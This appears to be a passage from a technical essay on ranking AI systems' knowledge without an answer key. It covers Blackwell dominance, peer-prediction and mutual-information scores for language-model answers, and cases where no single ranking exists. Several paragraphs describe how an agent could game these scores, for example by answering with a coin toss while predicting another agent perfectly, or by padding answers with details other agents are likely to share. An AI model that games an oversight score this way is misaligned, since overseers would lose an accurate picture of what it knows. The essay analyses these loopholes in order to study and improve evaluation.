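In general, if A dominates B and C's errors are unrelated to theirs, A's answer carries at least as much information about C's answer as B's does.

C is the least reliable of the three, but comparing the last two rows still puts A above B. Even an agent that was right 51% of the time would give the correct order, given enough questions. A weak reference does require more questions, though. With an answer key, A would lead B by 10 percentage points, and it would take about 100 questions for that lead to be two standard errors above zero. Measured by agreement with C, the lead is only 4 points, and reaching the same confidence takes about 650 questions.

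### Recovering accuracy from agreement

If all three agents' errors are unrelated, their agreement rates also reveal how accurate each one is. Let a, b and c be the accuracies of A, B and C, and let p_AB be the rate at which A and B agree. Two agents agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong, so p_AB = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This rearranges to

2p_AB − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the two expressions that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only A's accuracy:

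(2a − 1)² = (2p_AB − 1)(2p_AC − 1) / (2p_BC − 1)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and A is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for B and 70% or 30% for C. Since all three pairs agree more than half the time, either all three higher figures are correct or all three lower ones are. Agreement rates alone don't show which set is correct, because swapping right and wrong answers for all three would leave those rates unchanged.

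In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates the correct answers and the agents' error rates together. The usual version starts with guesses at the correct answers, often made by majority vote, and uses them to estimate each agent's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that this procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

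Parisi and colleagues found a direct calculation for any number of agents with unrelated errors. They code yes as +1 and no as −1 and compute each pair's covariance, which measures how strongly the two agents' answers vary together. They prove that the covariance of agents i and j is

(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is an agent's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. The imbalance b is the share of questions whose answer is yes minus the share whose answer is no. One number per agent therefore accounts for every pair's covariance, and sorting by that number ranks the agents. They suggest resolving the ambiguity between right and wrong by assuming that most agents do better than chance.

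An overseer can rank the agents without knowing b, but needs b to estimate their accuracies. If 90% of the answers were yes, 1 − b² would be 0.36. An overseer who wrongly assumed an even split would then estimate A, B and C at 74%, 68% and 62%, which are all too low but in the right order. The requirement that the agents' errors be unrelated is more serious, because two agents that make the same mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

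### Written answers

Counting agreements works for yes/no questions, but two written answers are almost never identical. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model's probabilities to estimate how much one written answer helps predict another. This score is called GEM, for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information.

A candidate and a reference respond to the same task, for example by each reviewing the same research paper. The language model computes the probability of the reference's review, piece by piece, once with the candidate's review in its prompt and once without. The candidate's score is

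log Pr(reference's review | candidate's review) − log Pr(reference's review)

averaged over many papers. If the probabilities are accurate, this average approaches the mutual information between the two agents' reviews. The reference's review doesn't have to be correct, or even especially good.

The score is formally linked to Blackwell's order, where the state is now the task, in this case the paper being reviewed. One candidate dominates another if someone who hasn't read the papers could garble its reviews to produce reviews like the other's. Deleting every other sentence of a review is one such garbling.

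Proposition 3.1 of the GEM paper gives a lower bound on the score of a candidate H that dominates a candidate L. It assumes that each candidate's review is independent of the reference's once the paper is fixed. It also assumes that, for every review H might write, the model's probabilities for the reference's review differ from the true ones by a *KL divergence* of less than some number ε. KL divergence is the extra log loss that a forecaster incurs on average by using the wrong probabilities. Under these assumptions, H's score is at least L's score minus ε as the number of papers grows without limit.

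The proof compares the two scores piece by piece. The term log Pr(reference's review) is the same for both candidates, so it cancels. If the model's probabilities were exact, H would score at least as high as L by the data processing inequality. Errors in the model's probabilities lower H's score by less than ε. They can only lower L's score too, because log loss is proper. The proposition therefore needs the model to be accurate only about H. (The published statement gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one the proof uses, which is the one described here.)

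Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong. In the running example, A's lead over B is only 0.033 bits. If the model estimated that A and C agree 76% of the time instead of 66%, A's score would fall from 0.075 to 0.039 bits, below B's 0.042. For a long review, the errors on individual words add up, so ε can be large even when the model is nearly right about each word.

Two reviews of the same paper also share its topic, and perhaps a style of writing, so one can help predict the other even if neither contains any judgment worth reading. GEM therefore first has a language model rewrite all the reviews in a uniform style. A variant, GEM-S, includes the paper's abstract in the prompt for both probability calculations, so a candidate gets no credit for information already in the abstract. Kong and Schoenebeck had a similar reason for paying separately for each level of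 their essay hierarchy. A counterpart of Proposition 3.1 covers GEM-S, with the same kind of accuracy condition.

### Source, target and expert

The method of Qiu and colleagues scores each answer against those of several other agents. Each comparison has three roles. The *source* is the participant whose answer receives the score, the *target* is the participant whose answer someone has to predict, and the *expert* is the language model that makes the prediction. For each question, their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

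1. Collect an answer from every participant.
2. Pick a source, a target and an expert.
3. Compute the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer without seeing the source's answer.
4. Compute it again after showing the expert the source's answer.
5. Add the logarithm of the second probability to the source's score, and subtract the logarithm of the first.
6. Repeat for every combination of source, target and expert.

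The expert doesn't need the correct answer. In the implementation, its prompt describes two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), and includes their answers to three earlier questions so the expert can infer how Bob tends to answer. The program then reads the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer to the new question.

Suppose the participants are A, B and C, and the expert knows how often each pair agrees. When A is the source and C the target, the expert initially gives C's answer a probability of 50%. If the two answers match, the expert gives C's answer a probability of 66% after seeing A's, and A gains log₂(0.66/0.5) = 0.40 bits. If they differ, the probability falls to 34% and A loses 0.56 bits. The answers match 66% of the time, so A gains 0.075 bits on average, which equals the mutual information given earlier.

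| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| B | 0.173 | – | 0.042 | 0.215 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.042 | – | 0.117 |

A and B still gain equally from each other, but A gains more from C, so the totals rank the three agents correctly.

The table leaves out the rounds in the published algorithm in which a participant is its own target. An ideal expert that had just read A's answer would predict it with certainty, so A would gain more by giving less predictable answers, even if they were noise. The proofs of the theorems also leave out these rounds.

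The experts are also scored, by the sum of the two log probabilities, which gives them a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe. Qiu and colleagues adapted the scheme from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023), by Schoenebeck and Yu, in which three agents take the three roles.

### What honesty earns

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the incentives their scores create. In both, each participant has a personal answer and can report either that answer or something else computed from it.

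Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can expect to gain by reporting dishonestly if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score.

In the running example, suppose B and C are honest and the expert trusts A's reports. When C is the target, A earns an average of 0.075 bits by answering honestly. If A always answered yes, it would lose an average of 0.078 bits, since its answer would match C's only half the time. If it reversed every answer, it would lose 0.231 bits.

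The second part of the theorem uses the data processing inequality twice. Once the experts have adjusted to whatever the participants are doing, a source earns the mutual information between its report and the target's. Distorting either report can't increase this information.

However, honesty can tie with another equilibrium. If every participant reversed every answer and the experts knew it, all the scores would stay the same. Schoenebeck and Yu likewise prove that, in their scheme, honesty scores strictly higher than any other equilibrium except those in which agents consistently relabel their answers. The same ambiguity between right and wrong arises when recovering accuracies from agreement rates.

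Theorem 2 allows the priors to differ, but it requires that all participants and experts draw them independently from the same population. One constant, I₀, caps how strongly any prior can link one participant's answer to another's. Another, L₀, caps the log ratio between the probabilities that two priors assign to a participant giving a particular answer.

The theorem applies to a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. If the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

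(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, no agent can expect to gain more than ε by departing from honesty when the others are honest. Here |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. In a large and varied pool, a lie tailored to one agent's beliefs is unlikely to work on the rest.

The pools need to be very large. For a yes/no question with I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. The formula divides by ε, but a step in the proof divides by ε², as bounds of this kind usually do, which would raise the figure to about 17,500. Qiu and colleagues also consider answers that can be any text of fewer than 1,024 characters. With the other numbers unchanged, the published formula would then require about 1.6 million participants and as many experts. Their experiments use only a handful of agents, so the results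 are separate evidence from the proof.

Both theorems compare honest and distorted reports from the same agent, not what two agents know. They connect to Blackwell's order because a distorted report is a garbling of an honest one. The same inequality therefore covers a less informed agent whose answers have the same table as a garbling of another agent's. GEM's proposition makes this comparison between agents explicitly. Qiu and colleagues note that, from the theory alone, one would expect their scores to work only for models trained to maximise them.

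### Replacing Shannon's measure

The scores described so far estimate Shannon's mutual information, the measure in bits. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace it with a measure based on *total variation distance*. For two agents' answers x and y, it is

½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

where P(x, y) is the probability that this pair of answers occurs together, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if the answers were unrelated. The measure is 0 for unrelated answers and can never exceed 1.

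In the running example, this measure is the agreement rate minus one half, which is 0.16 for A and C and 0.12 for B and C. Garbling can't increase it either. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality for a family of measures that includes this one and Shannon's.

One reason for the change is that an estimator with no prior knowledge of the answers can't establish a large amount of Shannon information from a realistic sample. In 1,000 pairs of long answers, each pair will probably appear only once. An estimator that looks only at which pairs recur then can't tell whether the agents were choosing from 20 million equally likely pairs or from vastly more. Agents choosing from 20 million such pairs can share at most about 24 bits, so the estimator can't safely claim more than that.

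Robertson and Koyejo prove a general version of this limit. For Shannon's measure, doubling the sample raises the limit by only 2 bits. For total variation, the limit at 1,000 pairs is within a ten-millionth of the measure's maximum of 1.

That result doesn't settle which score works better with language models. It applies to procedures that look only at which answers recur and ignore their content, whereas a language model reads the text. It also gives an upper bound on what anyone could establish in the worst case, and an actual estimate may fall far short of that bound even when the bound is high.

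The stronger reason for using total variation is practical. It turns the estimation into a yes/no test, which Robertson and Koyejo give to a language model they call the critic. They show it two answers and ask whether both respond to the same source, such as the same article. Half the pairs do, and the other half combine answers to different sources. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the critic labels "same" minus the share of mixed pairs that it labels "same".

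In the running example, the best critic outputs "same" whenever the two answers match. For A and C, this happens on 66% of real pairs and 50% of mixed ones, so the difference is again 0.16. A worse critic would get a smaller difference on average, so its errors can only lead to underestimates.

With total variation, the critic only has to judge whether a pair of answers is more likely to come from one source than from two. Shannon's measure also depends on how much more likely one source is, which is why GEM needs word-by-word probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) includes a proof that, apart from changes of scale, total variation is the only measure in the family for which the best critic is a bounded yes/no test. Each verdict can change the average only slightly, so one bizarre answer can't dominate it the way a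 near-zero probability can dominate a logarithmic score.

Total variation barely distinguishes between agents that all know a lot. Suppose a question has a million equally likely states and the reference always reports the exact one. An agent that also knows the exact state scores 0.999999, while an agent that knows only which of 1,000 equal-sized groups contains it scores 0.999. By Shannon's measure, the first agent has about 20 bits of information and the second about 10.

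Neither measure stops an agent from adding details that other answers are likely to contain, whether or not those details are useful. The data processing inequality covers only agents that distort information they already have, so an agent that goes back to the source for more material may raise its score even if its answer gets worse. Robertson and Koyejo say that their score measures information shared with other agents, not correctness.

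Xu and colleagues (2026) also show that if the estimated score is always within ε of the true measure, distorting an answer can raise its expected score by at most 2ε. But the error bound has to hold for every distorted answer an agent might submit, including answers unlike anything in the language model's training data, so ε may be large.

### From a higher score to dominance

If A dominates B and the independence condition holds, A's true score is at least as high as B's. The converse holds in the running example only because the questions are yes/no and each agent is equally reliable in both states. Any two such agents are comparable in Blackwell's order, so among agents that do better than chance, the one with the higher score dominates.

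With more states, a higher score can mean only that an agent knows the same sort of thing as the reference. In the eight-state example, B learns whether the state is in the lower or upper half. Suppose another agent, D, learns only whether the state is odd or even. If the reference reports the half, B scores 1 bit and D scores 0, and if it reports odd or even, the scores are reversed. Neither agent dominates the other, whichever reference the overseer has.

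If B's true score is higher than D's, D can't dominate B, because dominance would guarantee D at least as high a score. So if the gap between their estimated scores is larger than any error in the estimates, the overseer can conclude that B either dominates D or is incomparable with it.

The reference also limits how much knowledge the score can detect. A, which learns the exact state, strictly dominates B. But if the reference reports only the half, A and B both score 1 bit, and the overseer can't tell them apart. To do that, the overseer needs a reference whose answers depend on something that A knows and B doesn't.

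## The case against a single ranking of who knows more

In the eight-state example, B and D are incomparable because they know different facts about the state. Two systems can also be incomparable on a yes/no question, where there is only one fact to know.

Suppose Model X is right 80% of the time but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its table is the same as B's in the running example. Model Y gives the correct answer with certainty half the time and otherwise reports complete uncertainty.

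| True state | X: yes | X: no | Y: yes | Y: no idea | Y: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a system must guess on every question and gets 1 point for each correct guess, X averages 0.80 points per question. Y averages 0.75, because it is right on the half it knows and on half of the rest.

Now suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9 and abstaining scores 0. X would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should always abstain and score 0. Y answers only the questions it is sure to get right, and averages 0.5.

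Neither table is a garbling of the other. The most accurate garbling of Y's answers is right only 75% of the time, so it can't match X. A yes from Y is always correct, and adding noise to X's answers can't make a yes from X equally reliable.

Börgers (2023) proves in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* that, with two states, dominance can be checked using only choices between acting and not acting. Each choice has a threshold, the probability of yes above which acting is better. One source dominates another exactly when it is worth at least as much at every threshold. X is worth more at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and Y is worth more below 0.4 or above 0.6, so neither dominates the other.

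In the drug example, where an unsafe approval loses 3, the threshold is 0.75. Y's answer is worth 0.25 to the company and X's is worth 0.1. If an unsafe approval lost only 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and X's answer would be worth 0.3 while Y's would still be worth 0.25. So the company can't tell which system is more useful until it knows how bad an unsafe approval would be.

### Every score takes a side

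A single score has to put X or Y first, or call them equal. Which one it puts first depends on the formula:

| Score | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when every question needs a guess | 0.80 | 0.75 | X |
| Mutual information with the state (bits) | 0.28 | 0.50 | Y |
| Total variation measure with the state | 0.30 | 0.25 | X |
| Mutual information with C's answer (bits) | 0.042 | 0.059 | Y |
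| Total variation measure with C's answer | 0.12 | 0.10 | X |

The last two rows can be computed without an answer key, as long as there is a reference agent C whose errors are unrelated to those of X and Y. Replacing Shannon's measure with total variation, as Robertson and Koyejo recommend, reverses the ranking.

If either system dominated the other, it would score at least as high on both measures. So when the measures rank X and Y in opposite orders, by margins larger than the estimation errors, an overseer can conclude without knowing any correct answers that the two are incomparable.

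Mutual prediction also favors one system over the other. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, Y can correctly predict X's answer 65% of the time. X can do no better than always predicting that Y will answer "no idea", which is right half the time. Treating the better predictor as the more knowledgeable system would therefore rank Y first, although X is more useful to anyone who has to guess.

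Two systems can tie on the usual scores and still differ in usefulness. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, one system gets 10% of questions wrong when the true answer is yes and none wrong when it is no, while the other does the reverse. Both are right 95% of the time and carry the same number of bits. With the original drug payoffs, the first is worth 0.45 and the second 0.35. If a safe approval earned 3 and an unsafe one lost 1, the second would be worth more, at 1.45 compared with 1.35 for the first.

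*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar tie between two medical image classifiers. One gives a probability of cancer of 0%, 50% or 100%, and two thirds of its forecasts are 50%. The other gives 21% or 79%, equally often. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 79%, for example, happen 79% of the time. They also have the same *resolution*, a standard measure of how widely forecasts spread around the average. The first classifier is worth more to a doctor who treats when the probability is at least 25% (0.292 versus 0.269), but the second is worth more to a doctor who treats when it is at least 50% (0.144 versus 0.083).

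### How finely to divide the states

Even when a ranking exists, it may hold only for one way of dividing up the possible states. The main example in Rauh and colleagues' paper has three states, which we can think of as a cold, flu and pneumonia. Two tests, E and F, each come back negative or positive.

| Illness | Share of patients | E negative | F negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
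| Flu | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pneumonia | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

If a doctor only wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia, the tests are equally good. Each is negative for two thirds of the patients without pneumonia and for none of the patients with it.

Now suppose the doctor can give each patient one treatment. An antiviral earns 1 if the patient has flu, an antibiotic earns 1 if the patient has pneumonia, and nothing helps a cold. With E, the doctor gives the antiviral after a negative result and the antibiotic after a positive one, and earns 1/2 on average. With F, the doctor can earn at most 3/8 on average. F carries about twice as much information about the illness, 0.66 bits against 0.31, but much of that information helps identify colds.

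The contrast is sharper if the laboratory reverses E's result for one patient in a hundred. F is then strictly better than E at detecting pneumonia, but E is still worth 0.496 for choosing a treatment, compared with 0.375 for F.

Rauh and colleagues call this a paradox because one might expect F to be at least as good as E for every decision about the illness. E reveals nothing about the illness except whether the patient is likely to have pneumonia, and F is at least as good on that question. They conclude that it is difficult to formalise what it means to "know more".

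Flint thought the example showed the limits of Blackwell's order as a definition of knowledge. He regarded merging states as a computation, and argued that computation matters once information has to serve a goal. Suppose a channel corrupts the first digit of every message but transmits the second correctly. Swapping the two digits before sending them adds no information, but it helps a recipient who needs only the original first digit.

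However, Flint got the result backwards. He wrote that one source dominates on the full set of states but stops dominating once the states are merged. This can't happen, because dominance survives any processing of the states that applies to both sources. But dominance on the merged states can disappear when they are separated again.

A commenter under Flint's post denied that there was a paradox. The claim that F is at least as good covers decisions whose payoffs depend only on whether the patient has pneumonia. The doctor's payoffs also depend on whether a patient without pneumonia has flu or a cold, so the claim doesn't apply to the doctor's decision. The commenter thought the example showed how not to use Blackwell's order, but made no progress towards understanding knowledge.

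The commenter is right that there is no contradiction, but the commenter's explanation supports the case against a single ranking, because the order of E and F depends on which distinctions the decision-maker cares about. Likewise, a company that asks whether a compound is safe may rank two AI systems differently from a company that asks which organ the compound would harm.

Comparing systems on the finest division of states gives some protection, since a system that dominates there also dominates on every coarser division. But finer divisions allow more kinds of decision, so one system will less often do best on all of them.

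### What both systems know

On yes/no questions, an overseer who can't rank two systems can always describe what they have in common. For X and Y, this is the most informative source that both dominate. It gives no answer to one question in six and is right 80% of the time on the rest. X could imitate it by withholding some answers, and Y by sometimes guessing when it has no information about the answer.

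There is also a least informative source that dominates both. It knows the answer to half the questions, as Y does, and is right 60% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as X's.

With three or more states, such sources may not exist. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) gives an example with two sources. Each source always rules out one of three states and favours one of the other two by odds of 2 to 1. When both sources rule out the same state, they favour different ones.

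The proof uses choices between two actions. Each rule for choosing an action from a source's signal gives a point, whose three coordinates are the probabilities of choosing the first action in each of the three states. The points from all of a source's rules fill a solid. If one source dominates another, its solid contains the other's.

Each point in the overlap of the two sources' solids corresponds to a two-signal source that both dominate. A source that captured everything they have in common would need a solid that filled the whole overlap. But every face of a source's solid must look the same after a half-turn, and the overlap has triangular faces, so no such source exists. A similar argument shows that some collections of sources have no least informative source that dominates them all.

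### Limiting the decisions

The simplest way to restore a ranking is to consider fewer decisions. If everyone who relies on the systems needs to be more than 60% sure before acting, Y is at least as useful as X to all of them. But this ranking depends on who the users are, so it is no longer a ranking of who knows more in general.

A restriction that sounds harmless can also hide a large difference. Bertschinger and Rauh's example can be pictured as three bottles, one of which is poisoned. One informant identifies the poisoned bottle half the time and otherwise says nothing useful. The other always points out one of the two safe bottles, chosen at random.

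The first informant is at least as useful as the second for every choice between two actions. But suppose someone has to drink from one of the three bottles, and earns 1 if it is safe and loses 5 if it is poisoned. They always earn 1 with the second informant's help. With the first informant's help they earn 1 half the time and an average of −1 otherwise, for an overall average of 0. (The paper prints −2 for this figure, which appears to be a slip, but the second informant is better either way.)

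The commenter under Flint's post also objected that anyone who limits the decisions or the amount of computation could add the same limits to Shannon's theory. There would then be no special reason to define knowledge by Blackwell's order, since its appeal was that it covered every decision.

### Asking many times

Another reply is that one answer from each source may be too little to compare them. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) compare sources that each supply many signals about the same state, with unrelated errors. One source dominates another in large samples if, for every sufficiently large n, n signals from the first dominate n from the second. Their main result covers questions with two states.

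X and Y become comparable once each gives two answers. Combining two answers from X gives the right answer 80% of the time, the same as using one, because the two cancel out when they disagree. Y reveals the answer at least once in two tries with probability 3/4, and guessing the rest of the time raises its accuracy to 87.5%. Y leaves a decision-maker either certain or at 50%, and Börgers proves that it is enough to check thresholds equal to the beliefs the stronger source can produce. Y is ahead at 50%, so two answers from Y dominate two from X.

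For the general case, Mu and colleagues use *Rényi divergences*, which measure how different a source's signals look in the two states. If P and Q are the probabilities of a signal s in the true state and in the other one, the divergence of order t is

(1/(t − 1)) × log Σ P(s)ᵗ Q(s)¹⁻ᵗ

for any positive t except 1, where a limit takes its place. Larger values of t give more weight to signals that strongly favour the true state.

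At t = 1/2, the sum is the overlap between the two states' signals, Σ √(P(s)Q(s)). A smaller overlap makes the states easier to tell apart, and the overlap is 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y. With n answers, the overlaps are 0.8ⁿ and 0.5ⁿ, so the ratio of X's overlap to Y's grows with n. In the long run, each answer from Y helps distinguish the states as much as about 3.1 answers from X.

Mu and colleagues prove that, apart from some borderline cases, one source dominates another in large samples exactly when its Rényi divergences are higher at every order t and in both states. For some pairs, neither source passes this test, so neither dominates the other however many signals one collects. In one of their examples of such a pair, the first source is right two thirds of the time in either state. The second has a rare signal that favours one state by 3 to 1, which is stronger evidence than any single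 signal from the first.

Comparing a moderate number of signals can also mislead. Suppose that Y answers half the time and is right 80% of the time when it does, while X is right 69.5% of the time. Two signals from Y dominate two from X, but three from Y do not dominate three from X. Y does dominate for every sufficiently large number of signals.

This reply works only if the errors are unrelated. A clinical trial meets this condition by testing a drug on many patients. Asking an AI system the same question again may not meet it, because X may repeat its mistake and Y may give an uninformative answer every time.

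### Combining the answer with other information

An overseer usually has information besides one system's answer. Mu and colleagues prove that two incomparable sources can become comparable when the same independent source is added to each. Borderline cases aside, such a source exists exactly when one of the two original sources dominates the other in large samples.

C is such a source for X and Y. If an overseer already has C's answer, adding Y's answer is at least as useful as adding X's in every decision.

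If the overseer consults A instead of C, X and Y are incomparable again. Suppose acting earns 0.1 if the answer is yes and loses 0.9 if it is no, so the overseer needs to be 90% sure of a yes before acting. Together with A's answer, X's answer is then worth 0.027 and Y's is worth 0.025. If the overseer needs to be only 50% sure, Y's answer is worth more. Two overseers with the same decisions to make may therefore disagree about whether Y is always the better choice, because one consults C and the other consults A.

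### Measuring the gap

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test for dominance with a number, the *informativeness gap*. This is the largest advantage one forecaster has over another in any decision with two possible outcomes. The advantage would otherwise grow with the stakes, so the gap covers only decisions in which each action's payoffs in the two outcomes differ by at most 1.

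Between calibrated forecasters, one's gap over the other is twice its largest advantage in value across the threshold decisions. X's largest advantage over Y is 0.05, when everyone has to guess. Y's largest advantage over X is 0.10, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster dominates another when the other's gap over it is zero. Both gaps are positive here, so X and Y are incomparable.

Ranking Y first because 0.10 is more than 0.05 would mislead some users. Each number describes the decision most favourable to one system, and a user may face neither decision. Someone who has to guess on every question, for example, is still better off with X.

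Unlike Blackwell's order, the gap also applies to miscalibrated forecasters. Feng and colleagues assume that users take each forecast at face value. If X reported 99% confidence every time, a user facing the penalty of 9 would act on every answer and lose an average of 1 per question. An overseer who knew X's true accuracy would correct the reported confidence and abstain. The gap therefore combines what a system knows with how well it reports its confidence.

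A measure of who knows more can also change abruptly. A system might always know the answer but report a 51% chance of yes when the answer is yes and 49% when it is no. Someone who guesses whichever answer the system calls more likely is always right. If the two numbers were swapped, the same person would always be wrong, although each forecast would have moved by only two points. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that correctly recognises when one forecaster has an advantage, and when it has none, must sometimes jump after a tiny change in the forecasts.

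They tested four widely used language models on forecasts of the weather and of Bitcoin. In most comparisons, one model was at least as useful as the other, within a very small tolerance. This suggests that pairs like X and Y may be uncommon among similar systems doing similar work, though four models and two subjects are a small sample. The measure also separated models whose standard scores tied or conflicted. They found that several common methods of correcting calibration can make forecasts less useful even while reducing calibration error.

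Like the test for dominance, these calculations need known outcomes, so the overseer could apply them only to practice questions. The overseer would then have to assume that the systems behave similarly on the questions that matter.

### Naming the decision first

Hegeman and colleagues write that if neither system dominates, the absence of a ranking that holds in every context "is the correct conclusion". They recommend plotting each system's value at every threshold. A system whose curve is never below the other's is at least as useful for every decision. If the curves cross, the plot shows which system is more useful for which decisions.

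Their own data include a clear case, in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type, before and after seeing predictions from a program that was right about 94% of the time. The researchers corrected the novices' and the program's probabilities for calibration, then compared the curves that test for Blackwell dominance. The program's curve was far above the novices'. The comparison was graphical and pooled all the novices, but a gap that wide suggests the program was more useful whatever threshold a doctor used.

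An expert program and a group of beginners are easy to rank. Two strong AI systems may be closer in ability and differ more in when they answer and which mistakes they make, as X and Y do. A company choosing between such systems may need one for an early search, where a false lead does little harm, and the other for final approval.

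## Whether good prediction shows knowledge, noise or shared mistakes

Supporters of mutual prediction take better prediction as a sign of more information. Sceptics think the result depends on how varied each system's answers are and how the two systems are linked, which may have little to do with the question. When neither system dominates the other, there is no correct ranking, and mutual prediction can also give the wrong ranking when one system clearly knows more.

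Suppose one laboratory has a perfect test for a disease that affects 10% of patients. Another has a worthless test that comes back positive at random for half of all patients. Each laboratory reports its result and predicts the other's. The laboratory with the worthless test predicts "negative" every time and is right for 90% of patients. The laboratory with the perfect test is right for only half, because the other's results are random. The pairwise rule of Qiu and colleagues would favour the worthless test for 45% of patients and the perfect test for 5%.

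### Why the more varied answers win

Under log loss, there is an exact formula for this effect. An ideal agent that predicts B's answer from A's has an average penalty of H(B|A), the uncertainty about B's answer that remains once A's is known. The total uncertainty about the two answers is the same whichever one we learn first:

H(A) + H(B|A) = H(B) + H(A|B)

Rearranging gives

H(B|A) − H(A|B) = H(B) − H(A)

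The left-hand side is A's penalty for predicting B minus B's penalty for predicting A. The right-hand side contains only the entropy of each agent's own answers. So if each agent predicts from its own answer alone, the one whose answers vary more wins, regardless of what it knows about the state. The perfect test's results have 0.469 bits of entropy and the worthless test's have 1 bit, so the worthless test wins by 0.531 bits. In the eight-state example, A wins by 2 bits because its reports have 3 bits of entropy and B's have 1. A's reports varied more because A saw more, but the formula would give the same result if they varied more for any other reason.

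The effect disappears if the overseer scores each agent only on how much it improves on a blind guess, which is the best forecast someone could make knowing only how often the other agent gives each answer. But that improvement is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the same for both agents, so the two agents in every pair tie, as before.

### When an agent knows more than its answer shows

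A real asymmetry can return if the agents use more than their own answers to predict each other's. Suppose A sees B's answer as well as its own signal, and the errors in the two are unrelated. When they conflict, A follows its own signal, because that signal's 9 to 1 odds of being right outweigh the 4 to 1 odds for B's answer. A's answers are the same as before, so it is still right 90% of the time. But A now predicts B's answer correctly every time, while B predicts A's correctly only 74% of the time.

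To see where the difference comes from, let a and b be the answers, and let S_A and S_B be everything each agent observes. If each agent works out its answer from what it observes, their improvements on a blind guess are

A: I(a; b) + I(b; S_A | a)

B: I(a; b) + I(a; S_B | b)

The first term is the same for both agents. The second is the information an agent has about the other's answer beyond what its own answer reveals. This is 0.827 bits for A and 0 for B. Here the comparison correctly ranks A higher, because A has access to everything B does and more. Kong and Schoenebeck's essay example is set up the same way.

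But the term that breaks the tie measures knowledge about the other agent, and an agent could know a lot about the other agent and little about the question.

### A missed case and two false alarms

In the running example, where A doesn't see B's answer, mutual prediction doesn't distinguish the agents, even though A dominates B. If B's answer is the clerk's garbled copy of A's, the two agree 87.5% of the time, and if their errors are unrelated, they agree 74% of the time. Either way, each agent's best prediction is that the other will agree with it. These predictions are either both right or both wrong, so the agents tie under the pairwise rule however many questions the overseer asks, as would an infallible agent and one that was right 51% of the time.

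Noise can make the less informed agent the better predictor, so an overseer who assumes the better predictor knows more can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose C copies B's answer but flips it with probability 1/6, which makes C right 70% of the time. C also rolls a die for each question and adds the number to its report. B dominates C, because C's report is just B's answer with noise added. But C predicts B's answer 83% of the time, while B predicts C's full report only 14% of the time, since it has to guess the number as well.

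The overseer could ignore the die on a yes/no question. With written answers it is harder to know what to ignore, because a model may choose its examples, wording and order of points more or less at random. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style, as Xu and colleagues do, removes some of this variation but not the random choice of content.

The other false alarm involves an agent that sees B's answer and predicts it perfectly, but chooses its own answer by tossing a coin. The pairwise rule favours this agent on half the questions and never favours B. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues describe this strategy as a way to exploit any scheme that rewards agents for predicting others and for being hard to predict. The agent has all of B's information, so ranking it above B is defensible if the ranking is about what agents know. But an overseer who acted on the agent's answers would be right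 only half the time.

Their source-and-target scoring closes this loophole, since a coin toss would earn nothing. But they point out that it gives an agent no incentive to report knowledge unrelated to anything the others know.

### Comparing agents separately or together

All these failures occur because the two tables that determine dominance don't specify how the agents' signals are linked, and prediction depends on that link. A is wrong on 10% of questions and B on 20%. They disagree on 10% of questions if B is wrong whenever A is, and on 30% if they are never wrong on the same question. So the same two tables are compatible with any agreement rate from 70% to 90%. A single agreement rate is also compatible with many tables. An agreement rate of 74% fits these two agents, but it would also fit an infallible A and a B that is right 74% of the time.

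*Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "A is more informed than B". In Blackwell's sense, A has more accurate information about the state. In the second sense, A observes everything B observes and perhaps more, so A's signal is a *refinement* of B's. Refinement implies Blackwell dominance. It also lets A predict B's answer perfectly if B's signal fully determines that answer.

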